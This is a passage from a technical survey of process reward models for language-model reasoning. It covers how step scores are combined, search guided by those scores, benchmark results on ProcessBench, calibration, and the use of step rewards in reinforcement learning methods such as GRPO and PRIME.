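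A PRM scores each step, so choosing between solutions requires combining each solution's step scores into one number. The usual methods, such as taking the minimum or the product, can disagree. Suppose solution A has six steps that each score 0.9, and solution B has three steps that score 0.95, 0.7 and 0.95. A has the higher minimum (0.9 against 0.7), but B has the higher product (about 0.63 against 0.53).

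| Rule | Solution A | Solution B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.53 | 0.63 | B |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.70 | A |
| Last step | 0.90 | 0.95 | B |
| Geometric mean | 0.90 | 0.86 | A |

If each score is the probability that a step is correct, the choice between product and minimum depends on whether errors in different steps are independent. If they are independent in A, all six steps are correct with probability 0.53, the product. If all six steps are uncertain for the same reason, such as an ambiguous word in the problem, they are right or wrong together and the probability is 0.9, the minimum. Most real solutions fall somewhere between these cases, so A's probability of being correct lies between 0.53 and 0.9 and B's between 0.63 and 0.7. Because these ranges overlap, the scores alone don't determine which solution is more likely to be correct.

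The product also falls with every added step, even a harmless one. The geometric mean (the product's *n*th root, for *n* steps) removes this penalty on length, but it can hide a mistake. A solution with nineteen steps at 0.99 and one at 0.1 has a geometric mean of 0.88, so it ranks above a solution with five steps at 0.85, even though the longer solution has an estimated 90% chance of containing an error.

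A PRM trained on rollout labels needs a different rule, because its scores are forecasts of the final answer. Suppose one solution's scores are 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95, and another's are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. The second has the higher product and the higher minimum, although the PRM gives the first a 95% chance of being right. The early 0.3 only means that the problem looked hard at that point, and the last score already accounts for all the earlier steps. Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team found that the last score worked much better than the product or minimum for PRMs trained on rollouts, but worse than either for PRMs trained on labels from people or a model judge.

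The last score also suits a PRM that estimates whether the reasoning so far is free of unresolved errors, as the break-and-repair model of Gan and colleagues does. Multiplying such scores would count the same error again at every later step. Researchers often choose the rule by the form of a PRM's output rather than its meaning. In their June 2026 tests, for example, Jia and colleagues used the product for every PRM trained as a right-or-wrong classifier and the minimum for PRMs that output other kinds of number. The first group included Math-Shepherd's PRM, whose labels come from rollouts.

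Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, kept the solutions and their step scores fixed and changed only the rule for combining the scores. With the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM and 32 solutions per problem, the product and the geometric mean picked different solutions to 216 of 500 MATH problems, but the product's picks had the right answer 372 times and the geometric mean's 369 times. On GSM8K, the two rules disagreed on 121 of 500 problems and each got 447 right. The choice of rule therefore made almost no difference to the number of right answers, though it often changed the reasoning a reader would see.

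Zheng also removed one step from a solution, kept its final answer, had the PRM score it again and returned it to the pool. Removing a step removes a factor below 1, so the product of the step scores can rise even as the argument gets worse. Across seven scorers and two test sets, removing a step changed which solution was selected 9.6 percentage points more often under the product than under the geometric mean. For the Qwen PRM, the difference was one or two points, which could be chance.

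Han and colleagues combine the minimum step score with majority voting in two methods. The first accepts the most common answer if at least half of the solutions share it, and otherwise takes the solution whose weakest step scores highest. The second gives equal weight to an answer's popularity and its average score, after rescaling each so that the best candidate gets 1 and the worst gets 0. So if there are only two candidate answers, and one is more popular while the other scores better, they always tie, however lopsided the vote.

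### Search guided by step scores

Step scores can also guide a solution while the policy is still writing it, as in beam search. If the program keeps four partial solutions and the policy generates twelve possible next steps for each, the PRM ranks 48 candidates at every step, and the program keeps the best four. The program cannot recover a good partial solution after discarding it, so scoring errors do more harm here than in best-of-N.

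Gan and colleagues ran this search on 500 MATH problems with a small policy that solved 65.8% of them in a single attempt. With their own PRM, trained on both step labels and final answers, the search solved 76.0% with four proposals per partial solution and 79.8% with twelve. With a PRM trained only on final answers, it solved 73.1% and 74.9%. With a PRM trained only on human step labels, it solved 62.3% and 61.4%, fewer than the policy solved in a single attempt.

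One likely reason is that a PRM trained to judge correctness should give a restated fact full marks, so the search may keep partial solutions that contain no errors but make no progress toward an answer. Final-answer labels at least train the scorer to distinguish promising starts from unproductive ones. The human labels in this experiment also came from only a fifth of PRM800K, so a larger set might have worked better.

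Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, ask how accurate the scores have to be. They study sequential Monte Carlo, a relative of beam search that randomly copies or drops partial solutions according to weights computed from their scores. Their analysis focuses on the Bellman error, the mismatch between the score of a partial solution and the average score of its possible next steps. If this error is at most of order $1/T$ for a solution of $T$ steps, the computation needed grows only polynomially with $T$, whereas it can grow exponentially without such guidance.

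This is because errors compound across steps. An error of 1% per step can grow to a factor of 2.7 over 100 steps, and an error of 10% to a factor of nearly 14,000. The theorem gives a condition for efficient search but does not establish whether existing PRMs meet it on long solutions.

For tasks that involve taking actions, a common, simpler search is to sample several possible actions and take the one that scores highest. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) uses a general-purpose model to do the scoring and evaluates this search on two tests of agents. It reports that choosing among nine actions at each step, instead of taking the first, raised one model's success rate from 48.7% to 55.7% on TauBench and another's from 49.8% to 54.3% on Terminal-Bench.

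### One ranking reversed

To compare label sources, Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs from the same base model and tested each one on both finding errors and choosing answers. The error-finding test used the solutions in ProcessBench. In the answer-choosing test, each PRM selected one of eight solutions to each problem in seven test sets, using the product of the step scores. The table gives first-error F1 on the four parts of ProcessBench, then the average accuracy of the chosen answers.

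| Source of labels | Solutions | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Rollouts, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3% |

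Training on human labels produced the best model for finding errors, and it took the least data. The human labels covered only MATH problems, yet their advantage over rollout labels was largest on the two harder olympiad sets. Models trained on rollout labels performed best on school problems and far worse on olympiad problems. This is consistent with how rollout labelling fails, since on a hard problem the policy often fails even from a correct step, and that step is then labelled as an error.

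In the last column, the Qwen team's rollout data ranks first and the human labels third. This ranking deserves less weight than the one by F1, because the rollout PRM leads the human-label PRM by only one point in best-of-8 accuracy but trails it by 16.4 points in F1. Most of that one point comes from a single test set, Minerva Math, where the rollout PRM scored 41.9% and the human-label PRM 37.1%, a difference of 13 of the 272 problems. Averaged over the other six sets, the rollout PRM leads by less than 0.4 points. It is safer to conclude that being far better at finding errors didn't help the human-label PRM pick answers than that it did harm.

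The rows also differ in which models wrote the solutions. GPT-4 wrote those in PRM800K, while Qwen models wrote the 860,000, and a Qwen model wrote the solutions that the PRMs had to choose between. The cleanest comparison is between the judge and the Qwen team's rollouts, because their labels cover the same solutions. The reversal is smaller in that comparison but still present, with the judge's labels 6.4 points better for finding errors and 0.6 points worse for picking answers.

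Gan and colleagues found something similar in 2026 when they trained versions of their PRM on only one kind of label. Dropping the step labels hardly changed best-of-N accuracy (74.2%, against 74.4% with both kinds) but lowered first-error F1 by 9.6 points. Dropping the final-answer labels lowered accuracy by 2.4 points and F1 by 7.5 points. Final-answer labels alone were therefore nearly enough for best-of-N selection, but the PRM needed both kinds to find errors well.

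### Why best-of-N overlooks bad reasoning

Best-of-N counts a choice as right if its final answer is right. Rollout labels predict whether the final answer will be right, so a PRM trained on them is trained to predict what best-of-N measures. It did well even though the Qwen team combined all the scores by multiplying them, which suits rollout scores badly.

A PRM that judges steps strictly can choose a wrong answer because it correctly finds an error in a better candidate. Suppose one solution reaches the correct answer despite a false step in line 3, and another reaches a wrong answer because of a subtle slip in its last line. A strict PRM that catches only the first error will pick the wrong answer, while a PRM that misses both has a good chance of picking the right one. In ProcessBench, 3.5% of the school arithmetic solutions with right answers contain a wrong step, compared with 51.8%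 of those for Omni-MATH problems.

Zhang and colleagues checked how often open PRMs located the error in these solutions. ProcessBench has 521 of them, only seven from GSM8K. They average the results for the benchmark's four parts, which gives those seven solutions a quarter of the weight, so the figures here pool all 521 instead.

| PRM | Errors located behind right answers |
|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd's released PRM | 14% |
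| EurusPRM-Stage2 (implicit reward) | 21% |
| Trained on PRM800K | 33% |
| Qwen team's released PRM, 7 billion parameters | 56% |
| Qwen team's released PRM, 72 billion parameters | 66% |

Apart from its own two releases, every PRM the Qwen team tested missed most of these errors. This failure matters most in practice because checking the final answer would miss the same errors. Best-of-N evaluation can't reveal the failure, and even gives higher scores to PRMs that have it.

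The Qwen team also looked at where each PRM put its lowest score. For four of the PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's and both EurusPRMs, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. If its position were random, it would fall there about 12% of the time in an eight-step solution. The lowest score determines a solution's rank under the minimum, and largely does under the product, so these PRMs often ranked solutions almost entirely by their final answers. The researchers conclude that tuning PRMs for best-of-N has made them more like ORMs.

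The scores do show a PRM behaving like an ORM, but much of this pattern could come from the training labels alone, without tuning for best-of-N. If a PRM learns the probability of success, its scores for a solution with a wrong answer should reach zero only at the end, because the policy could still have recovered before then. A perfect predictor would therefore give its lowest score to the last step of nearly every such solution.

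The clearest evidence that best-of-N depends little on judging steps comes from two of the Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter models, an ORM and a PRM. The ORM picked answers with 68.9% accuracy and the PRM with 69.3%. When the team had the ORM score every partial solution, its F1 for finding the first error was 38.9, compared with 78.3 for the PRM.

Best-of-N shows whether a scorer raises the share of right answers for one policy, one number of samples and one rule for combining scores. That is the right test for a user who only needs answers, provided that the baseline is majority voting, which beat all four PRMs in the Qwen comparison. Best-of-N doesn't show whether the chosen reasoning is sound or whether the PRM can find where a solution fails. Testing for either requires solutions with marked errors.

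### Redundancy, circularity and tool use

In ProcessBench, a model only has to find the first error, of any kind. *PRMBench* (2025) sorts faults into three groups. Simplicity covers redundant steps and circular arguments, soundness covers false or inconsistent steps, and sensitivity covers subtler matters, such as a missing condition. Sensitivity also includes whether the PRM accepts different valid solutions to the same problem.

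The differences between groups follow from the training labels. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM scores 71.0 out of 100 for soundness but only 49.0 for redundancy. The team trained it to judge whether steps are correct, and redundant steps usually are. PRMBench counts them as faults, so the low score partly reflects a different definition of a good step. Other parts of the test hardly separate models. Nearly every model scores above 90 for accepting alternative solutions, and several score 100.

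*ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) extended step labels to models that call several tools in turn. It has 485 prompts with answers that people edited or verified, and 1,731 step labels. OpenAI's o1-preview, the best of the 16 models tested, gave the right final answer to 61.8% of the prompts and agreed with 80.2% of the step labels.

The researchers also trained a PRM and an ORM on synthetic data and had each rank attempts at the tasks. The PRM's top choice was right 19% more often when a base model made the attempts and 11% more often when a fine-tuned model did. This best-of-N advantage for step labels is much bigger than the one the Qwen team found in mathematics. Tool use may favour step labels because an early call with the wrong arguments can spoil everything that follows, but the two studies differ in so many other ways that this is a guess.

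Newer tests cover the same question as ToolComp but use newer models. In 2026, Fan and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, on AgentProcessBench. They measure how well a model locates errors by the share of all attempts, flawed or not, on which its verdict matches the human one. If 60% of the attempts had no errors, a model that approved everything would score 60% on this measure, but not on first-error F1.

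### Calibration

Ranking solutions requires only that better ones score higher. If every success probability were squared, the scores would no longer be accurate probabilities, but the ranking would stay the same. Calibration matters when a decision depends on the score's actual value, such as whether to give up on a problem or how many solutions to sample.

*Know What You Don't Know* tests this on the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM by comparing its scores with the success rates of rollouts from six policies. The scores were too high in nearly all cases. On MATH problems, the expected calibration error ranged from 0.10 for a strong policy to 0.28 for a weak one. On problems from AIME, a harder competition, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.51. The highest error was for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, whose real success rate differed from the PRM's scores by about 50 percentage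 points on average.

Some of that gap arises because the Qwen team built this PRM to judge whether steps are correct, not to forecast whether the solution will end up correct. The PRM also doesn't take into account which policy will finish the solution, so no single score could be right for both a weak policy and a strong one. The test shows that the scores are bad forecasts, but they could still be good judgements of steps.

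Bad forecasts are costly if someone uses them to set a budget. If a policy succeeds with probability $p$ per attempt, the number of attempts needed for at least one success with probability $C$ is

$$N = \frac{\log(1 - C)}{\log(1 - p)},$$

rounded up. For $C = 0.99$, a policy with $p = 0.5$ needs seven attempts and one with $p = 0.1$ needs 44. If the PRM reports 0.5 when the truth is 0.1, the user stops after seven attempts and has only a 52% chance of a success among them.

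The researchers retrained the PRM's output layer on rollouts from each policy to predict several estimates of the success probability, including a cautious one that the true probability should exceed nine times in ten. On AIME, calibration errors fell below 0.1 for all six policies. They then used the cautious estimate to decide how many solutions to sample, up to 64. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, this gave 62.2% accuracy with about a third of the samples, compared with 64.4% for the full 64. With the original PRM scores, the method stopped after about one sample per problem and got 46.7%, the same as a single attempt. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) uses the same budgeting scheme but predicts the range of likely success rates differently.

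A forecast that depends on the policy has to be redone for each new policy, so calibration is less fixed than it sounds.

### New subjects and stronger policies

The first PRMs transferred badly even between mathematics datasets. Skywork-PRM-7B, an open PRM from 2024, had a first-error F1 of 70.8 on GSM8K and 21.0 on Omni-MATH. Zheng and colleagues, who introduced ProcessBench, found that the open PRMs of the time generally did worse than both ordinary language models prompted as judges and a PRM that the team had trained on PRM800K.

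A change of policy can be as disruptive as a change of subject. Gan and colleagues had a PRM trained on human step labels choose among solutions to MATH problems by six policies, using its score for the last step, and averaged the results over pools of 8 to 128 solutions. These are three of the policies:

| Policy | One attempt | Human step labels | Final-answer labels | Both (Gan and colleagues' PRM) |
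|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 43.6% | 57.2% | 60.5% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.2% | 79.9% | 83.2% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 51.6% | 46.0% | 62.4% | 63.3% |

For the last policy, which reasons at length, picking a solution at random would have beaten the PRM trained on human labels. This may be because the people who labelled PRM800K mostly stopped at the first mistake, so the PRM's training data contained very little reasoning in which a mistake is fixed. When a policy reasons at length, it often tries an idea, finds the fault and starts again. A PRM that has learned to treat an error as final will give such a solution a lower score even if it recovers. Final-answer labels avoid this problem because they mark a solution as correct if it recovers and reaches the right answer.

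Transfer to other kinds of task can work better. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues trained a PRM on mathematics alone, then tested whether it could find the earliest mistake in records of agents doing household tasks, shopping online and answering research questions. The 14-billion-parameter version identified the right step in 54.0% of cases, compared with 28.0% for GPT-4.1 with a plain prompt and 45.0% for GPT-4.1 with AgentDebug, a method designed for such records. Unlike most PRMs, this one also uses the steps that follow when it evaluates a step. This should help with agents, since a bad action may look reasonable until its consequences appear.

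### ProcessBench in 2026

Most papers on new PRMs still report ProcessBench scores. The table gives first-error F1 for some of the best PRMs. For comparison, it includes o1-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, used as a judge.

| Scorer | Year | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, prompted as a judge | 2024 | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
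| Qwen team's PRM, 72 billion parameters | 2025 | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| GPRM, 14 billion parameters | 2026 | 74.7 | 79.3 | 73.9 | 75.3 | 75.8 |
| GenPRM, 7 billion parameters | 2025 | 73.7 | 77.9 | 71.8 | 73.8 | 74.3 |
| Qwen team's PRM, 7 billion parameters | 2025 | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 |

In November 2026, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues reported that GPRM, a PRM that uses later steps to judge earlier ones, beats strong baselines by 5.4 points, but in their own results it is only 1.5 points above GenPRM. They don't list the Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter PRM, which is five times as large as GPRM and for which *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* reported a score of 78.3 in April 2026. Using later steps still seems to help. In the GPRM researchers' analysis, a scorer given only the earlier steps misplaced the first error in 37.6% of cases, and adding the later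 steps cut this to 15.7%. However, such a PRM can't guide a search until the policy has finished every candidate.

The top scores in the table have hardly changed in two years, mainly because the people who publish these scores work on small PRMs. Scores for the strongest general models of 2026 are hard to find. They would probably be of limited use, since o1-mini already does about as well as one of the ProcessBench experts would have, and above that level label errors start to obscure the differences between models.

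The test still separates lower-scoring models by their skill at finding errors. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that guessing by position finds at most about 19% to 23% of the first errors in the GSM8K, MATH and Omni-MATH parts, even though errors tend to come early in these solutions. Two small judges, with 7 and 24 billion parameters, found between 32% and 52%.

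A PRM's F1 score can stay almost the same while its behaviour changes. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) describes further training that makes a PRM more likely to flag errors. On the MATH part of ProcessBench, the share of first errors it found rose from 67.0% to 72.6%, while the share of error-free solutions it accepted fell from 91.1% to 82.0%. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, went from 77.2 to 77.0. The stricter version might suit someone checking a proof before publication but not someone filtering training data.

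A more serious limitation of ProcessBench is its solutions, which average between five and nine steps. *LeanPRM* (2026) contrasts them with the proofs in *Hard2Verify*, whose correctness is difficult to establish. Some papers, such as *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026), now report results on both tests.

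## Step scores as rewards in reinforcement learning

To improve the policy with step scores, a trainer has to turn them into rewards, because using them only to choose among finished answers leaves the policy unchanged. However, a score that ranks solutions or finds errors well can still be a bad reward.

### How a reward changes the policy

Suppose first that the only reward is $R$, for the final answer. The trainer moves the policy's parameters in the direction

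$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n} (R - b)\, \nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\Big].$$

The gradient on the right is the direction that makes step $y_i$ more probable after the text before it. The bracket is its weight, so the update makes the step more probable when the bracket is positive and less probable when it is negative. The baseline $b$ is a reference value for the reward, such as the policy's usual success rate on the problem. Subtracting $b$ makes the updates less noisy and, as long as $b$ doesn't depend on $y_i$, leaves their average unchanged. The reward minus the baseline is an estimate of the step's advantage, or progress.

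Every step in a response gets the same weight here. With a separate reward $r_j$ for each step, the weights differ:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big(\sum_{j=i}^{n} r_j - b_i\Big)\, \nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\Big].$$

Step $i$ gets credit for its own reward and all later ones, but not for earlier ones, which it cannot have influenced. Some trainers discount the later rewards, and a few count only the step's own. If every reward but the last is zero, the formula reduces to the first one.

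The main algorithms differ in where the baseline comes from. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a critic, a second network that reads the text so far and predicts the reward to come. The critic is usually about as large as the policy, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* notes, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the critic and compares $G$ responses to the same prompt:

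$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

If two of eight solutions are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so every token in the right solutions gets an advantage of +1.73 and every token in the wrong ones gets −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

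### The argument for step rewards

The usual argument for step rewards is that a single final reward assigns the same credit or blame to every step, whereas step scores locate the error and so help the policy learn faster.

The first premise is true of a single response, as the boat solution showed, and the problem grows with length. According to Zhang's survey of credit assignment, a solution to a grade-school problem is about 500 tokens long, and one to a hard competition problem is 10,000 to 30,000 or more. In one reported set-up, agents that fixed software used about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If such an agent makes one wrong tool call on its third turn, dozens of good actions afterwards get the same penalty.

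Averaged over many responses, the final reward assigns the right credit to each step, but it is very noisy. Suppose a step raises the policy's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6. With a baseline of 0.5, each response that contains the step gives it a weight of +0.5 or −0.5, and these weights average 0.1, which equals the step's progress. With 100 such responses, the standard error would still be about 0.05, half the size of the effect.

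If noise is the only problem, there are other ways to reduce it. An accurate critic predicts the chance of success before and after each step, and the difference measures the step's progress, so a good critic is already a kind of PRM for the current policy. But critics are hard to train well. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports no improvement from adding a critic to a plain policy-gradient method. Drawing more samples also reduces the noise, but takes more compute.

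Neither remedy helps much when the policy almost never succeeds. With a 1% chance of success, all eight responses in a group fail 92% of the time, and it takes 299 samples to have a 95% chance of at least one success. A critic trained on those failures learns to predict failure. A scorer trained on something else, such as human labels or another model's rollouts, can still give a higher score to a failed attempt that set up the right equation than to one that didn't. So the argument is strong only when the step scores add information that the policy's own results lack, rather than just forecasting those results.

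The second premise also depends on the PRM's accuracy. If the PRM gives the low score to the wrong step, it trains the policy to avoid that particular step, whereas a final reward would not have singled out any step.

### Rewards that cancel

Step rewards can also change which policy is best. Suppose each correct step earns 1 point and a correct final answer earns 1 more. A correct four-step solution earns 5 points, while a solution with ten correct steps before an error earns 10. The best policy under this reward keeps writing correct steps until it reaches the length limit set in training.

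Reward shaping avoids the problem by rewarding changes. The trainer picks a function $\Phi$, called a potential, which gives a number to every partial text, and rewards step $i$ with $\Phi_i - \Phi_{i-1}$. The rewards for a whole response then add up to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\Phi_i - \Phi_{i-1}) = \Phi_n - \Phi_0,$$

since everything in between cancels. $\Phi_0$ depends only on the prompt. If $\Phi_n$ is also the same for every finished response, shaping adds the same constant to all of them, and whichever policy was best before is still the best. Setlur and colleagues take the idea from work that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999.

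Progress has this form, with success probability as the potential. The success probability of a finished answer isn't constant, but it is 1 or 0 and therefore equals $R$. If a trainer gives progress a weight of $\lambda$, the total reward for a response is

$$R + \lambda\,(R - V^{\mu}_0) = (1 + \lambda)R - \lambda V^{\mu}_0,$$

which ranks responses exactly as $R$ does, whichever policy $\mu$ supplies the success probabilities. Raw correctness scores don't cancel, so their total depends on how many steps the policy writes.

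A reward that doesn't change which policy is best also doesn't correct that policy's faults. The boat solution's progress rewards add up to the same total as a flawless solution's, because both end in 16. A trainer who wants sound reasoning for its own sake needs a reward that changes which policy is best, such as a penalty for the first wrong step.

If each step also gets credit for all later progress, as in the second gradient formula, the progress from step $i$ onwards adds up to $R - V^{\mu}_{i-1}$. The subtracted term depends only on the text before step $i$, so it acts as a baseline and drops out of the average update. This leaves the average update from the final reward, multiplied by $1 + \lambda$. Progress rewards credited this way can therefore reduce noise, but on average they change only the size of the update.

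### Whose progress counts

Setlur and colleagues avoid this by weighting step $i$ by their combined score, $V^{\pi}_i + \lambda A^{\mu}_i$, which leaves out the progress that later steps make. The cancellation no longer applies, so the choice of $\mu$, which they call the prover, now matters. The risk is that a large enough $\lambda$ will reinforce a step that helps the prover but hurts the policy.

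They prove a condition under which the method should work, in an idealised setting with exact success probabilities. Up to a constant, the improvement from one small update is at least

$$\operatorname{Var}_{a \sim \pi}\big[A^{\mu}(a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[A^{\mu}(a)\,A^{\pi}(a)\big],$$

averaged over partial solutions. The first term is large when the prover's chances differ a lot between the steps the policy might write. The second is negative when prover and policy disagree about which steps help. Take the earlier example of two possible next steps, from which the policy succeeds 10% and 30% of the time, and suppose it writes them equally often:

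| Prover | Success after each step | Variance term | Agreement term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 10%, 30% | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Best of 4 attempts | 34%, 76% | 0.043 | 0.021 | 0.064 |
| Best of 32 attempts | 97%, almost 100% | 0.0003 | 0.0017 | 0.002 |

Four attempts roughly triple the guaranteed improvement, and 32 attempts nearly abolish it.

In a toy experiment, a small network had to learn to write ten tokens containing a hidden sequence of five. It learned very little from the final reward alone. When it was also rewarded for progress, measured with a prover of intermediate strength, it succeeded every time within 350 iterations. Much weaker or stronger provers gave no benefit.

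In the main experiment, the researchers trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH. The rewards came from a scorer trained on over 300,000 partial solutions per policy, with about 20 rollouts from each, and kept fixed during reinforcement learning. Compared with using outcome rewards alone, adding progress rewards raised test accuracy by more than 7 points for both model sizes, and the policies improved about six times as fast per training iteration. Earlier attempts to use automatically trained PRMs as rewards had gained only 1 or 2 points.

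Surprisingly, the 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both policies. During training, the policies soon became stronger than both provers tested, but the fixed scorer continued to help. The policies trained with progress rewards also kept more variety in their attempts. When a perfect judge could pick the best of up to 128 attempts, the 2-billion-parameter policy trained with progress rewards scored more than 7 points higher than the one trained with outcome rewards. From 64 attempts upwards, the policy trained with outcome rewards did worse than the model before reinforcement learning.

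The sixfold speed-up excludes the compute needed for the scorer, whose labels took roughly six million rollouts per policy. For a single training run, that could easily cancel the saving. The gain in final accuracy is harder to attribute to the extra compute, and it fits the view that the prover supplies information the policy's own results don't contain.

### A scorer that learns alongside the policy

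A fixed PRM becomes outdated as the policy starts to generate text unlike the PRM's training data. Keeping it current with human labels or rollouts would mean labelling new steps after every policy update. PRIME, a method from Cui and colleagues, avoids this by using the implicit reward, which scores each token but needs only right-or-wrong labels for whole responses. Training already produces those labels when it checks the answers.

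PRIME starts with three copies of one model, as policy, scorer and fixed reference. In each round the policy writes four responses to each of 256 prompts, and a program checks the answers, by matching the result in mathematics and by running tests on code. The trainer drops prompts that are too easy or too hard, updates the scorer on the checked responses and then updates the policy. Token $t$ of response $k$ gets the weight

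$$A^k_t = \sum_{s=t}^{T} \gamma^{s-t}\Big(r_{\phi}(y^k_s) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq k} \bar r_{\phi}(y^j)\Big) + R_k - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq k} R_j.$$

Here $r_{\phi}$ is the implicit reward of a token, $\bar r_{\phi}(y^j)$ is its average over response $j$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $K$ is 4. The formula compares each response with the other three. If only one of the four is right, the last two terms give it +1 and each of the others −1/3.

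The scorer starts out identical to the reference model, so every token reward is initially zero. Starting this way worked better than using a scorer trained beforehand on 500,000 extra examples. When the researchers froze that pre-trained scorer, it became less accurate at telling right responses from wrong ones as training went on, while scorers that kept learning became more accurate.

The baseline was the same algorithm with only the final reward. After 240 steps of training a 7-billion-parameter model, PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven tests of mathematics and code, against 36.9% for the baseline and 28.8% before reinforcement learning. Its largest leads over the baseline were 5.0 points on 500 MATH problems and 4.9 on OlympiadBench, and the two methods tied at 20.0% on AIME 2024. PRIME reached the baseline's training reward in 40% as many steps. The scorer made each step take 28% longer,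 so PRIME needed about half as many hours. The headline gain of 15.1 points is the difference between the model before reinforcement learning and the final model, after 592 steps, and most of it can't be due to the token rewards.

More samples didn't close the gap. With 16 responses per prompt for both methods, PRIME still led by about 4.4 points.

It is less clear whether better credit for individual tokens explains the lead. Cui and colleagues compared two uses of the same scorer, without discounting. As a critic, it gave token $t$ the weight $R - v_{t-1}$, where $v_{t-1}$ is the sum of the token rewards before $t$. As a source of rewards, it gave the weight $R + (r_t + \dots + r_T)$. The second did far better, and they concluded that PRMs are more useful as reward models than as value models. But the token rewards from $t$ onwards add up to $v_T - v_{t-1}$, so the two weights differ only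 by $v_T$, the scorer's total for the whole response, which is the same for every token. Compared with the first, the second in effect added an ORM's score to the final reward. Giving every token that total, with no token rewards, would test how much the finer credit contributes.

### Step credit already inside GRPO

Sullivan and Koller prove that GRPO with only a final reward already assigns credit to steps, as a PRM does, whenever responses in a group share a beginning.

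In one example, six responses have rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.42. The last three, including the best one, open with the same three tokens. GRPO raises the probability of those tokens for the response that scored 1 and lowers it for the two that scored 0. Because the tokens and the text before them are identical, the three updates act on the same probabilities and add up to three times their average. The result is the same as if a PRM had given the opening a reward of 0.33, the mean of the three outcomes, and GRPO had compared that with 0.42. The opening becomes less probable, although the best response begins with it.

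The hidden step score estimates the probability of success, using the other responses in the group as rollouts. The proof assumes one update per batch and a loss averaged over all tokens in the group, a common default in training software.

Some responses in a group almost always share a beginning. When Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with groups of six, only 12 of 6,700 groups had no shared beginnings. A shared beginning can be as short as one token, so this count doesn't show how much of a response receives separate credit, but the shared portion grew sharply as the policy converged. They also argue that the loss is flawed because it weights an opening in proportion to the number of responses that share it, which can lock in a common approach or suppress a good one. Dividing each token's loss by that number raised average accuracy on five mathematics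 tests by 1.6 to 7.4 points in three of four comparisons and lowered it by 0.2 points in the fourth. Some of the tests are small, so the individual differences are uncertain.

The paper suggests that trainers may need fewer costly PRMs as a result. This follows for PRMs that estimate the policy's own chance of success, since GRPO already computes a rough version of that number without a separate model. It doesn't follow for PRMs whose scores come from people, other policies or judges, and GRPO's estimate doesn't help in a group where every response fails.

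### When a step is an action

For an agent, a step is an action and the environment's response, such as opening a fridge and seeing what is inside. Environments often reward only complete success. ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, gives no reward for a half-finished task. WebShop, a simulated shop, can grade a purchase by how many of the requested features it has, but, as *VH-GPO* (2026) explains, its training set-up rewards only a perfect match.

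Several kinds of step reward used in mathematics are also used to train agents. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) computes the implicit reward for whole actions and trains the scorer on pairs of attempts at the same task. *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a simpler method, DM-PRM, which doesn't train a scorer. It sends the record of an attempt to Jev 1.13, a commercial model that gives probabilities for the answers to yes-or-no questions, along with a question for each step about whether it made progress towards completing the task.

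If $p_i$ is the answer for step $i$, and $\bar p$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation over all steps of the eight attempts at the task, the step's weight becomes

$$A_i = A^{\text{RL}}_i + w\,\frac{p_i - \bar p}{\max(s,\, 0.1)}.$$

$A^{\text{RL}}_i$ is the advantage from the trainer's existing algorithm, and $w$ is 1 for ALFWorld and 0.3 for WebShop. The new term exists even when all eight attempts fail, which happened in the first round of training for 9 of 16 tasks in ALFWorld and 14 of 16 in WebShop.

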